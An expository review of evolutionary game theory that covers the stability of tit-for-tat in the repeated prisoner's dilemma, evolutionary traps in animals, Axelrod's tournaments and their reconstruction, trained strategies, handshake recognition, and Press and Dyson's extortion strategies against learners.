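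A steady supply of defectors would preserve tit-for-tat's ability to retaliate, because it would put unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage. This may partly explain why mutation can help cooperation, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds for the infinitely repeated game. But there have to be enough defectors. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) considers the possibility that tit-for-tat players use extra energy to interpret their opponent's last move. If this lowers their payoff by 0.3 points per game, 1% of the total, tit-for-tat outperforms always cooperate only while defectors exceed about 3% of the population. Below that, selection removes the ability to retaliate much faster than drift would.

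### Can any rule be stable in the repeated game?

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every rule that doesn't involve chance has the same problem as tit-for-tat. They were responding to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work had suggested that reciprocal cooperation was evolutionarily stable.

Part of the reason is that every rule has neutral mutants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that for any rule in a repeated game, some different rule behaves identically against the original and against itself. The two rules differ only in situations that neither pairing produces, so they tie in every comparison. The original therefore fails the second ESS condition, which requires it to do strictly better than the mutant.

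A tie alone gives neither rule an advantage, so Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument depends on a third rule. Brembs works through an example with two variants of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Suppose that mutation keeps a few suspicious players in a tit-for-tat population. When one of them meets a tit-for-tat player, the two take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player expects 23.7 points. A tit-for-two-tats player does not retaliate against the first defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on, and it expects 27 points. Since tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats otherwise earn the same, the more forgiving rule becomes more common even without drift.

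A different opponent can exploit that forgiveness. Someone who defects in every other round never defects twice in a row, so a player using tit-for-two-tats never retaliates. The opponent expects 40.5 points and the user 14.2. Against tit-for-tat, the same opponent would have expected 26.3 and the user 23.7. Selection removed that protection because forgiving the only uncooperative players present earned more points than retaliating.

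Boyd and Lorberbaum's result requires the game to be long enough. In Brembs's account, the probability of another round must exceed the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). With the usual payoffs these are 1/2 and 1/3, so games averaging just over one and a half rounds are long enough. It also requires that several kinds of mutant can be present at once. Brembs adds that Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to rules that involve chance.

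Other researchers continued to call tit-for-tat stable, partly because they defined stability differently. Kuhn (2025) compares the definitions in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*. Axelrod required only that no single mutant earn more against the resident rule than the resident earns against itself. Tit-for-tat meets this condition if the game is long enough. Boyd and Lorberbaum also required that any mutant that ties with the resident do no better than the resident against any third rule. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak used a weaker condition, under which a small group of invaders may persist but cannot drive the residents to extinction.

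Many rules meet Bendor and Swistak's condition, and depending on the rule, the level of cooperation can be anything from none to complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they also found that no population can resist every invading group as large as itself. Tit-for-tat can resist groups of nearly that size when the game is very likely to continue. But these guarantees apply to one small invasion at a time, and a series of neutral invasions can shrink the residents' share of the population until they are no longer the majority.

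### How populations leave an equilibrium

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) covers repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict and another round is likely enough. It proves that, whatever equilibrium the population is playing, some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The paper calls this an indirect invasion, because the second mutant could not have succeeded alone. In the standard example, always cooperate drifts into a population playing tit-for-tat, and always defect then invades.

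Indirect invasions can also lead from defection to cooperation. Among players who always defect, suspicious tit-for-tat is a neutral mutant, since it defects first and then copies its opponent's defections. A rule that cooperates for two rounds and then plays tit-for-tat loses about 2 points to each permanent defector but reaches lasting cooperation with each suspicious tit-for-tat player. In the ten-round game, it can invade once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population. Even permanent defectors, who seem the hardest players to exploit, have untested responses, and here drift in those responses allows cooperation to invade.

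A proof that a path exists leaves open whether evolution will find it. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses simulations to examine this question. Each strategy was a finite state automaton, a simple machine whose current state determines whether it cooperates or defects and which state comes next after each possible move by the opponent. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or redirect a transition, and the machines could grow to any size. The simulations began with everyone defecting. In the illustrated runs, which had 512 or 1,024 players, the population moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

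They also wrote an algorithm that computes the best reply to any given machine, which shows whether the machine is a best reply to itself. In large populations, nearly all the rules that became common passed this test. Yet the populations kept leaving these equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the departures in populations of more than 500, and for 100% in some cases with 1,000 players. So a rule can be a best reply to itself, spread through a whole population, and still be replaced later because of responses it never had to use.

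García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not end the cycles, and that the way new strategies arise matters more. That follows for a population in which any rule can eventually appear, but it does not mean that every rule is equally easy to exploit or lasts equally long. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect in finite populations with mutation. The population cycled through all three, but under some conditions it spent almost all its time at tit-for-tat. Cooperation fell modestly when García and Traulsen included every rule that reacts to the opponent's last move, so using only three rules somewhat overstates cooperation.

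### Mistakes as a test

Drift can alter a response only if the situation that calls for it hardly ever arises. If players sometimes defect or cooperate by accident, every situation arises occasionally, so every response affects someone's payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a deterministic rule can then be an ESS after all. It must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including those that only mistakes can produce. Always defect and a modified version of tit-for-tat both meet this requirement. Ordinary tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes, because a single accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a tiny error rate reduces two tit-for-tat players in a very long game to an average of 2.25 points per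 round, the same as two players who choose at random.

*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that the original impossibility result may be a technicality that depends on players being "too perfect". If every player has at least a small probability of making the wrong move, exactly three rules that remember only the last round are evolutionarily stable. The first is always defect. The second cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1).

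Win-stay, lose-shift is on the list because of the particular payoffs used. In the ten-round game, a player using this rule against a permanent defector alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector receives 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. The defector averages 31.1 points in total, slightly more than the 30 for mutual cooperation, and the rule's user averages 4.7. If the temptation payoff T were 4 instead of 5, the defector would earn only 25.8 and would do better to cooperate. A population could therefore settle on win-stay, lose-shift when T is 4, with mistakes testing every response, and become exploitable if T rose to 5.

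Mistakes also test some responses much more often than others. If players err once in a hundred moves, a situation that requires two independent errors comes up about once in ten thousand. In a finite population, payoff differences that rare have much less effect than chance, so the response can drift almost as freely as if the situation never arose.

### When players know which round is the last

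Everything so far assumes that players can't tell when the game will end. Suppose it lasts exactly ten rounds. A player who follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 points against a tit-for-tat player, who earns 27 and has no round left in which to retaliate. Once everyone defects in the tenth round, players do better by defecting in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium is to defect throughout.

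Evolution may take a long time to reach the outcome this argument predicts. In simulations, Nachbar (1989), *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that defectors eventually exploit and eliminate cooperation, but that partial cooperation can flourish for long periods first. He also argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation because the restricted list of competing strategies removed the pure defection equilibrium. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, compared two lists of strategies in a model with continual mutation. Defection from the first round was the only equilibrium with either list. With one list, a low enough mutation rate always led to stable defection, but with the other, the population could cycle between mixtures of strategies.

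The round number is a cue in the sense of the first section. García and van Veelen point out that an automaton with too few states cannot count to the last round, so the argument for defection fails and other rules can be equilibria. Tit-for-tat could therefore be selected among players who can't count and then meet one who can. Its user would lose 3 points in the last round, but under the definition used here this is exploitation only if the user could also have learned to count.

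### Evolutionary traps

Animals depend on cues because they can rarely observe directly what matters to them. A female insect can't check whether her eggs will survive in a pond, so she may respond to the way its surface reflects light. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, use the word "trap" for cases where people suddenly alter the environment and such a cue no longer predicts a good outcome. An animal is in an ecological trap when a formerly reliable cue leads it to choose a poor habitat. "Evolutionary trap" is the broader term, and covers the same kind of mistake in any decision that affects survival or reproduction, such as what to eat or whom to mate with.

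*How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) sets out a test for whether a bad choice is an evolutionary trap, drawn partly from *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013). Researchers must show that animals like the worse option at least as much as the alternatives, and that those that choose it survive or reproduce less well. The trap is called an equal-preference trap if the animals have no preference between the options, and a severe trap if they prefer the worse one.

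In a made-up example, a good nesting site produces two surviving offspring per adult, a trap site produces 0.4, and one site in ten is a trap. Adults without a preference average 1.84 offspring, however many sites they inspect. Adults that prefer trap sites, and settle in one if they find it, average 1.34 after inspecting five sites each. After inspecting ten, they average 0.96, and the population shrinks. Careful searching would have been harmless or useful before the trap sites appeared, but here it gives the adults more chances to find a site with the misleading cue.

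In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported a severe trap for Australia's giant jewel beetle. Males mobbed discarded beer bottles and ignored fertile females nearby. Robertson and Blumstein explain that males judge mates by their size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture. The bottles were short and brown, with bumps around the base that resembled a cluster of females. The manufacturer later removed the bumps, and the males went back to mating with females, which suggests that the texture was essential to the attraction. The fault was narrow, since the beetles' rule worked again as soon as one feature of the environment changed back.

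Mayflies and other aquatic insects make a similar mistake with asphalt. Light reflected off water is polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, and the insects use this to find places to lay their eggs. Some artificial surfaces polarise light more strongly than a stream does. Robertson and Blumstein describe how street lamps on bridges draw insects up from the river, and how lamplight reflected from the road then makes the asphalt look like unusually attractive water. The insects lay their eggs on the asphalt, and the eggs die. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* notes the same outcome for artificial surfaces in general.

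Researchers have found ways to interrupt this attraction. Lamps at the base of a bridge keep the insects near the water, where they lay their eggs successfully. Solar panels attract aquatic insects in the same way as roads, and a grid of white lines that don't polarise light eliminates the attraction. These remedies are better evidence about the rule than the original observation, because they change one cue and leave the rest of the scene almost unchanged.

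Traps affect many kinds of animals. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 with clear evidence of a trap in species whose conservation status was known. Those papers covered 100 species, about half of them threatened with extinction. The search can't show how often old cues fail in new environments, because it looked for papers about traps and did not count the cues that continued to work. The high proportion of threatened species also doesn't show that traps endanger animals, because scientists may study rare species more, as Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge. A few cases do document serious harm, including the loss of an entire population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly. *Evolution of the polycrisis*, a more recent review, adds seabirds that can't tell plastic from plankton and extends the idea to people, with the overconsumption of sugar as an example.

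### Escape by learning or further evolution

An animal can learn to escape a trap if it survives its first mistake, recognises the result as bad, and gets another chance. Many traps fail at least one of these conditions. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps allow an animal only one response in its lifetime. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road and dies soon afterwards cannot learn what happened to them.

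Evolution can correct the rule across generations if some members of the population already respond differently and the population lasts long enough. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman warn that a population may fall below a critical size before it adapts. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways a trap can arise. In the model, extinction is more likely when an existing habitat deteriorates than when people add a new, deceptively attractive one. A plausible explanation is that adding habitat leaves the old refuge intact for animals with unusual preferences. The model also suggests that rapid evolution could rescue many populations.

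In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred spider mites for ten generations under three selection treatments based on which host plant the mites chose. The mites initially preferred cucumber to tomato, and to the researchers' surprise, this preference did not evolve even as it became maladaptive. The experiment introduced no new cue, so it shows that a trap can appear while a population is adapting, if its preferences change more slowly than the benefits of the options. However, the result comes from one laboratory population over only ten generations.

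*Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* notes that evolution in response to human activity may shift one trait in a useful direction while pushing related traits away from their best values.

### Cues that another animal imitates

Neither the bottles nor the road gained anything from the insects, so in the terms used here the beetles' and mayflies' rules are degraded rather than exploited. The distinction is less clear in some of Robertson and Blumstein's other cases. Andean bears prefer high-quality habitat, where poachers kill them. If the poachers choose those places because the bears do, they are exploiting the bears' rule, although biologists call the situation a trap.

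Predatory fireflies are a clearer case of exploitation. In many firefly species, a male flashes as he flies and a female of his species answers with a flash that has characteristic timing. *Photuris* females imitate the answers of other species' females and eat the males that approach. A male that ignored every answer would be safe but would never mate, so responding can remain worthwhile even though it sometimes kills him. He is exploited in the strict sense only if he could do better with another rule, such as approaching more slowly or checking the flash more carefully.

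The imitator also depends on the signal remaining useful. If false answers became too common, males would do better to ignore all answers or look for another cue, and the imitator would go hungry. But a road loses nothing if it attracts mayflies until none are left, so a trap may do more damage when no exploiter depends on it.

An exploiter can respond when its victims improve. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which then feed the cuckoo chick. Many host species have evolved to reject eggs that look different, and this has favoured cuckoos whose eggs closely resemble the host's. But hosts that reject eggs sometimes throw out one of their own by mistake. Suppose that rejecting a cuckoo's egg saves three chicks, and that in nests without a cuckoo's egg, mistaken rejection loses a tenth of a chick on average. Rejection then saves more chicks than it loses only if cuckoos lay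 in more than about 3% of nests. Below that level, selection favours hosts that accept every egg, and the defence disappears for the same reason that tit-for-tat's retaliation does when there are too few defectors.

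## How do evolved strategies fare against opponents they never met?

The organiser of a computer tournament can replace the opponents and leave everything else unchanged, which is rarely possible in nature. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod ran two famous tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. As Axelrod recounts in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first. Each program played all the others, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first. Axelrod circulated the results and invited new entries for the second tournament. He received 62 programs from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and tit-for-tat won again.

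Tit-for-tat won both tournaments, but the entrants in the second knew how the first had gone, so the two sets of opponents weren't independent. The wins are therefore weaker evidence that tit-for-tat is good in general than two independent wins would be.

### Evolution against eight opponents

Axelrod then tried to evolve a better strategy. Each strategy was a string of 70 genes, and each gene stood for "cooperate" or "defect". Sixty-four genes gave a move for every possible history of the last three rounds, and six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. The strategies played 151 rounds against each of eight programs from the second tournament. Axelrod picked those eight because a strategy's scores against them accounted for 98% of the variation in scores against the whole field. Each run began with 20 random strings and lasted 50 generations, in which high scorers had more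 offspring.

In 29 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy did about as well as tit-for-tat and nearly always made the same choices. In the other 11, it scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. These better strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, to test the opponent's response. They then established mutual cooperation with most of the opponents and exploited the one that allowed it, but achieved somewhat less cooperation with two others.

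The evolved rules in this experiment exploited one of the eight opponents. Nobody planned this; it happened because selection fitted the rules to opponents that could not adapt. Their extra 5% therefore came from playing those particular opponents, and Axelrod judged the rules "probably not very robust in other environments". If the eight opponents had also been evolving, the exploited one would have become rarer and the advantage would have shrunk.

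Axelrod also ran the same algorithm with the 20 strategies playing one another. Cooperation collapsed at first, because most of the random strategies did not respond to their opponents' moves, and defection is the best reply to such a player. After ten or twenty generations, strategies that returned cooperation became common enough to do well together, and scores recovered.

### Rebuilding the second tournament

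Tit-for-tat's second victory could have been due to luck, to the other entries or to its own merits. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, could separate these explanations because the original entries survive as code in Fortran, an old programming language. They changed only what modern compilers required and connected the old programs to a modern tournament library. They also had to work out one match length, because Axelrod reported five games per pair averaging 151 rounds but listed only four lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308). The fifth must have been about 156.

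Some of the programs make random choices, so the result varies from one run to the next. In 25,000 reruns, tit-for-tat won 63% of the time, and k42r, a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third, won 31%. K42r behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual defection, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile. Tit-for-tat deserved its win, but with different random numbers k42r could easily have won and become the famous strategy instead.

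The field helped too. Players cooperated in 75% of all moves, and many entrants had designed their programs to get along with something like tit-for-tat. To see how much this mattered, Knight and colleagues added strategies that other people had written since. When they added one of 209 newer strategies at a time, tit-for-tat remained the best of the field in 177 cases. With two, three or four additions, it came first in between 61% and 75% of the possible fields. (These figures count different fields, apparently with luck averaged out, so they can't be compared with the 63% above.)

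With all 209 added, for a total of 272 strategies, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16. The best of the original entries was k42r, in 16th place. Eleven of the top 16 had been trained by computer. They cooperated with one another and, unlike tit-for-tat, took advantage of weaker players. Tit-for-tat fell behind because the larger field contained more players that others could exploit. It was not exploited itself, since an opponent can betray it at most one more time than it betrays the opponent.

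Mistakes changed the ranking even without new entrants. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random in the original field, k42r finished tenth and beat tit-for-tat. They note that the test is a little unfair, since the entrants would have prepared for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them. Still, k42r could already recover from mistakes in 1980, though it had little chance to do so then.

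### How the trained strategies exploit weaker ones

The trained strategies come from Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used several formats:

- A lookup table lists a move for each of 64 cases, defined by the opponent's first two moves, its last two moves and the player's own last two.
- A finite state machine works like the automata in the previous section, with up to 16 states.
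- A hidden Markov model is similar, but its moves and its changes of state can involve chance.
- A neural network calculates a move from 17 facts about the match, such as the opening moves, the latest moves and how often each player has defected.

In each generation, an evolutionary algorithm scored 40 candidates of a given format against opponents from a public library of strategies, kept the best ten and replaced the rest with altered copies. It ran for 500 generations by default. For some strategies, Harper and colleagues instead used a search method that moves candidates through the space of possible settings towards the best ones found so far.

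In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, the top 11 were all trained. They rarely beat their opponents by much, or at all. The 16-state machine outscored its opponent in about a third of its matches. Always defect outscored its opponent in more than 90% of its matches but finished outside the top 15, because its own score was low in most of those wins.

One of the simplest trained strategies can exploit others without ever defecting first. Its move depends only on the last round. After mutual cooperation it always cooperates, and after mutual defection it cooperates with probability 0.12. If it cooperated and its opponent defected, it cooperates again with probability 0.52. If it defected and its opponent cooperated, it always defects again. Suppose an opponent defects once and then goes back to cooperating. If the trained strategy retaliates, it keeps defecting for as long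 as the opponent cooperates, earning 5 points per round while the opponent earns nothing. Tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation after one round.

An opponent who knew these probabilities would gain little from them. In a long match without mistakes, provoking this strategy loses far more points than it gains, so the best reply is to cooperate throughout. Mistakes easily degrade its performance, however. A player using it who defects by accident against a cooperator keeps defecting, as if the exploitation were deliberate. Two players using it each earn 3 points per round without mistakes, but only about 1.9 in the long run if 5% of moves go wrong. Two tit-for-tat players would each earn 2.25 under the same conditions.

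The best strategies trained by Harper and colleagues never defected first, while Axelrod's best evolved strategies always did. This is probably because each set was suited to its own training opponents, and Harper and colleagues included several that retaliate harshly, such as Grudger, which never cooperates again after a single defection. In a match of 200 rounds, a player who defects against Grudger scores at most 204 points, instead of 600 for cooperating throughout. Against an opponent that always cooperates, constant defection scores 1,000 points instead of 600. Testing opponents with an early defection therefore raises a player's total score only if unconditional cooperators are at least about as common as players like Grudger.

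### Were the opponents really new?

A fair test of a trained strategy needs held-out opponents, which were never used in training. The 176-strategy tournament largely lacked them, because its field came from the same library as the training opponents. The 272-strategy tournament was a somewhat better test because it added the revived programs from 1980, which did not include most of the training opponents, but three-quarters of its field still came from the old library. The top two trained strategies kept their places there, and most of the others fell by only one or two. Near the top, the strategy that gained the most was a human-designed version of tit-for-tat, which rose from 12th to third.

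Noise is a harder test because it alters how every opponent behaves. Harper and colleagues trained some strategies with 5% of moves reversed and compared them with similar ones trained without noise. The table gives average points per round. DBS is a human-designed strategy for noisy games that analyses the opponent's play during the match.

| Strategy | Tournament without noise | Tournament with 5% noise |
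|---|---|---|
| 16-state machine, trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network, trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS | 2.857 | 2.573 |

All strategies score lower with noise because accidental defections disrupt cooperation. The machine trained without noise loses more than the one trained with it, and the lookup table, which came first without noise, drops out of the top 15. For the 16-state machine, training with noise lowers the score by 0.033 points in a tournament without noise and raises it by 0.140 in a noisy one, so it is worthwhile if at least about one in five tournaments is noisy.

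DBS won the noisy tournament, and most of the trained strategies had never met it during training. It may not have exploited them, because its average covers all its opponents, and it could have gained its lead against weak players or by keeping up cooperation with strong ones. The averages show only that noise degrades the trained strategies.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the field much more. They drew more than 11,000 random selections of 3 to 195 strategies from the library and ran each through four kinds of tournament, with or without noise and with fixed or random match lengths. No strategy did well everywhere, but the 16-state machine trained with noise typically finished in the top 2% in three of the four kinds and in the top 5% in the fourth, which combined noise with random lengths. (For the noisy and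 random-length kinds, these figures cover only tournaments with moderate settings.) Its counterpart trained without noise typically finished in the top 1% at fixed length, but only in the top 8% once there was noise.

Glynatsi and colleagues also found that a tournament's winner usually cooperated about as often as the average player in that tournament. Tit-for-tat does this automatically by copying its opponents, which may explain much of its early success.

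The same question applies to newer training methods. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a strategy that has a memory of two rounds and earns more than nearly all the others in the study. It learned by playing classic and hand-written strategies, so its success does not show how it would do against an opponent who had studied it.

### Recognising one's own kind

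A strategy that wins tournaments might still be displaced from a population. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested 164 strategies in populations of up to 14 players, with two strategies in each population. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a random player until only one strategy was left.

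The 16-state machine trained for tournaments was the best invader in the larger populations. Starting as one player among 14, it took over the population 21% of the time on average, three times the rate expected by chance. But when the tournament-trained strategies were already common, none of them ranked among the 16 best at keeping out a single newcomer. The best defenders used a handshake, a fixed sequence of opening moves that includes a defection. They cooperated with players who made the same moves and defected against most others. Two machines that the researchers trained for this kind of population evolved a handshake that no one had programmed.

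Neutral drift, described in the previous section, probably explains most of the weakness of the tournament-trained strategies. It lets a single newcomer that never defects first take over a population of 14 about 7% of the time. Strategies that use a handshake prevent this by defecting against the newcomer.

A handshake is also a cue that an opponent can fake. Two of the hand-written strategies, Collective Strategy and Handshake, begin by cooperating once and then defecting once. Collective Strategy stops cooperating if its partner defects later, but Handshake doesn't. An impostor who copies the opening and then always defects would earn 994 points against Handshake in 200 rounds and leave it with 4. Handshake's user is exploited in the strict sense, because Collective Strategy was available and would have earned far more. The results are consistent with this weakness. In populations of two,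 Handshake prevailed only 0.6% of the time against one opponent, while Collective Strategy never did worse than about 50% against any.

People have also used handshakes to win tournaments. In a 2004 anniversary tournament with more than 200 entries, a team from the University of Southampton entered many programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. Some of them then sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's. The team won, but the winning program owed its success to opponents its own team had entered. An earlier version of *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Glynatsi et al., 2020) quotes the complaint that this "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma" because the prisoners are not supposed to communicate.

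### When mutation and turnover decide which rule wins

The tournament organisers chose which strategies competed, whereas *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) let the strategies evolve and changed only how quickly players mutated or died. Its 1,024 players lived on a grid and played one round with each of their eight neighbours at every step. Five genes set a player's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At every step, a fixed share of the players died at random and the offspring of neighbours replaced them, with successful neighbours more likely to reproduce.

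When 1% of players died at each step, the population evolved to cooperate at a mutation rate of 0.5% per gene and to defect at 5%. The switch came at around 2.5%, or around 1.5% when offspring could come from anywhere on the grid. A higher death rate also favoured defection. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain that higher mutation and death rates both make opponents harder to predict. Mutation makes relatives less alike, and deaths cut relationships short, which leaves players less time to use what they have learned about a partner. The payoffs never changed, so the success of cooperation depended on the opponents a player faced.

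When they switched the mutation rate back and forth during a run, the population soon evolved towards the behaviour that suited the new rate. This adjustment does not help a player who still uses the old rule. The average cooperative rule that evolved under slow mutation and turnover cooperated with these probabilities:

| Situation | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| First round | 0.647 |
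| After mutual cooperation | 0.989 |
| After being betrayed | 0.234 |
| After betraying the opponent | 0.318 |
| After mutual defection | 0.448 |

If 1% of players die at each step, two neighbours play about 50 rounds together on average. An opponent who always cooperates with this rule then earns 2.84 points per round, and one who always defects earns 2.49. If the death rate rises to 10%, the two play only about five rounds together. Cooperating now earns the opponent 2.50 and defecting earns 2.66. The defector leaves the rule's user with 0.59, which is below the security level of 1. Faster turnover has made the rule exploitable while its payoffs and instructions stayed the same. (The probabilities are averages over many evolved players, so the calculation illustrates the danger and does not describe any one of them.)

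Language models have had similar problems. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments between classic strategies and language models that are now old. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile settings, while Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated nearly all its rivals, including the OpenAI model. This is closer to exploitation than the effects of noise are, because Gemini adjusted its play to the opponent and benefited from doing so. But each setting was run only once, with 24 players, so the differences between the companies' models may not be reliable.

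### When the rules of the game change

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, kept the players the same and changed the game. They took 30 prisoner's dilemma strategies from the same public library and tried them with 20 altered sets of payoffs. Some changes were harmless, such as multiplying every payoff by 100. Others reversed the order of the payoffs, so that cooperating became the better move whatever the opponent did. They also had ten simple poker programs play two-player Texas hold'em under five altered rules:

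- The players' hands change places before the cards are revealed.
- The ranking of hands changes, so that a weak hand can beat a strong one.
- The ranking of individual cards changes.
- The deck contains only tens and higher cards.
- Players can only call or fold before the first shared cards appear, and can only bet everything or fold afterwards.

Performance was measured as a strategy's share of the wins or, in poker, its share of the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperate and always defect varied most, with average shares from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the payoffs. The shares of tit-for-tat and its relatives hardly changed. The change was statistically significant for 28 of the 30 strategies. In poker, exchanging the hands shifted the result of an average pairing by about 9 percentage points, and changing the betting limit shifted it by about 7. The other three changes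 had smaller effects. No player tailored its behaviour to another, so the strategies that did worse were not being exploited.

Tit-for-tat's results are steady partly because of how they are measured. It copies its opponent, so the two finish almost level whatever the payoffs are, even when both do badly. In one altered game, both players receive 60 points if they make the same move and 20,000 if they make different ones. Kejriwal and colleagues report that every strategy scores 0.5 there and conclude that the choice of strategy doesn't affect the payoff. The choice doesn't affect who wins, but it does affect the payoff, since two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each per round when they could earn 20,000.

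The poker results suggest that the programs can be exploited even under the ordinary rules. A program that moved at random had the highest average share under the altered rules, but under the ordinary ones it also took about three-quarters of the money from one of the most elaborate programs. Six of the ten programs fold if the opponent bets everything after the first shared cards appear. An opponent who knew this could win every pot that reached that stage against them by betting everything.

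## Can an opponent exploit a rule that keeps learning?

The poker programs in the last section fold to a large bet however often they lose money by doing so. A player who learned from those losses would start to call. But a learner's future moves depend on its past payoffs, so an opponent who knows how it learns can influence those moves. The opponent may accept a poor result now to teach the learner a habit that the opponent can profit from later.

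### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that even a simple fixed strategy can take advantage of a learner. Press and Dyson considered memory-one strategies, which base each move only on the last round. If the game goes on indefinitely, four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round, are enough to specify such a strategy.

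Some memory-one strategies force the two players' average payoffs into a fixed linear relation, whatever the opponent does. One of Press and Dyson's examples, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, guarantees that

X − 1 = 3(Y − 1)

where X is the average payoff of the strategy's user and Y is the opponent's. Mutual defection pays 1, so anything the opponent gains above that level brings the user three times as much. Press and Dyson call this extortion with a factor of 3.

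Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a short proof of the linear relation in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The table applies this relation to the example. For the round just played, the third column uses a cooperation probability of 1 if the player cooperated and 0 if the player defected.

| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change in that chance | (X − 1) − 3(Y − 1) in the last round |
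|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is 26 times the third. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column therefore averages zero too, which gives the relation above. This argument doesn't depend on how the opponent chooses its moves, so a longer memory or a rapidly changing strategy won't help the opponent avoid that relation.

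The opponent can still decide how much both players earn. If it always defects, both earn 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and earns about 3.73 points per round, while the opponent earns about 1.91. A learner that tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff therefore tends to become more cooperative. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run, the learner ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 points per round, while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

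A higher extortion factor gives the extortioner more but leaves the learner with less reason to cooperate. If the learner always cooperates, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 as the factor grows, while the learner's approaches 1, the same payoff it could get by defecting.

The learner is exploited in the strict sense, even though cooperation is its best reply to this extortioner and 1.91 is well above its security level of 1. The extortioner chose its strategy because it expected the learner to adjust. Against tit-for-tat, the same strategy would lead to mutual defection, since tit-for-tat equalises the players' payoffs and the only equal payoffs that satisfy the relation are 1 and 1. An opponent who knew that it faced tit-for-tat would do better to cooperate, and both players would earn 3. Extortion is therefore worthwhile because the learner is flexible.

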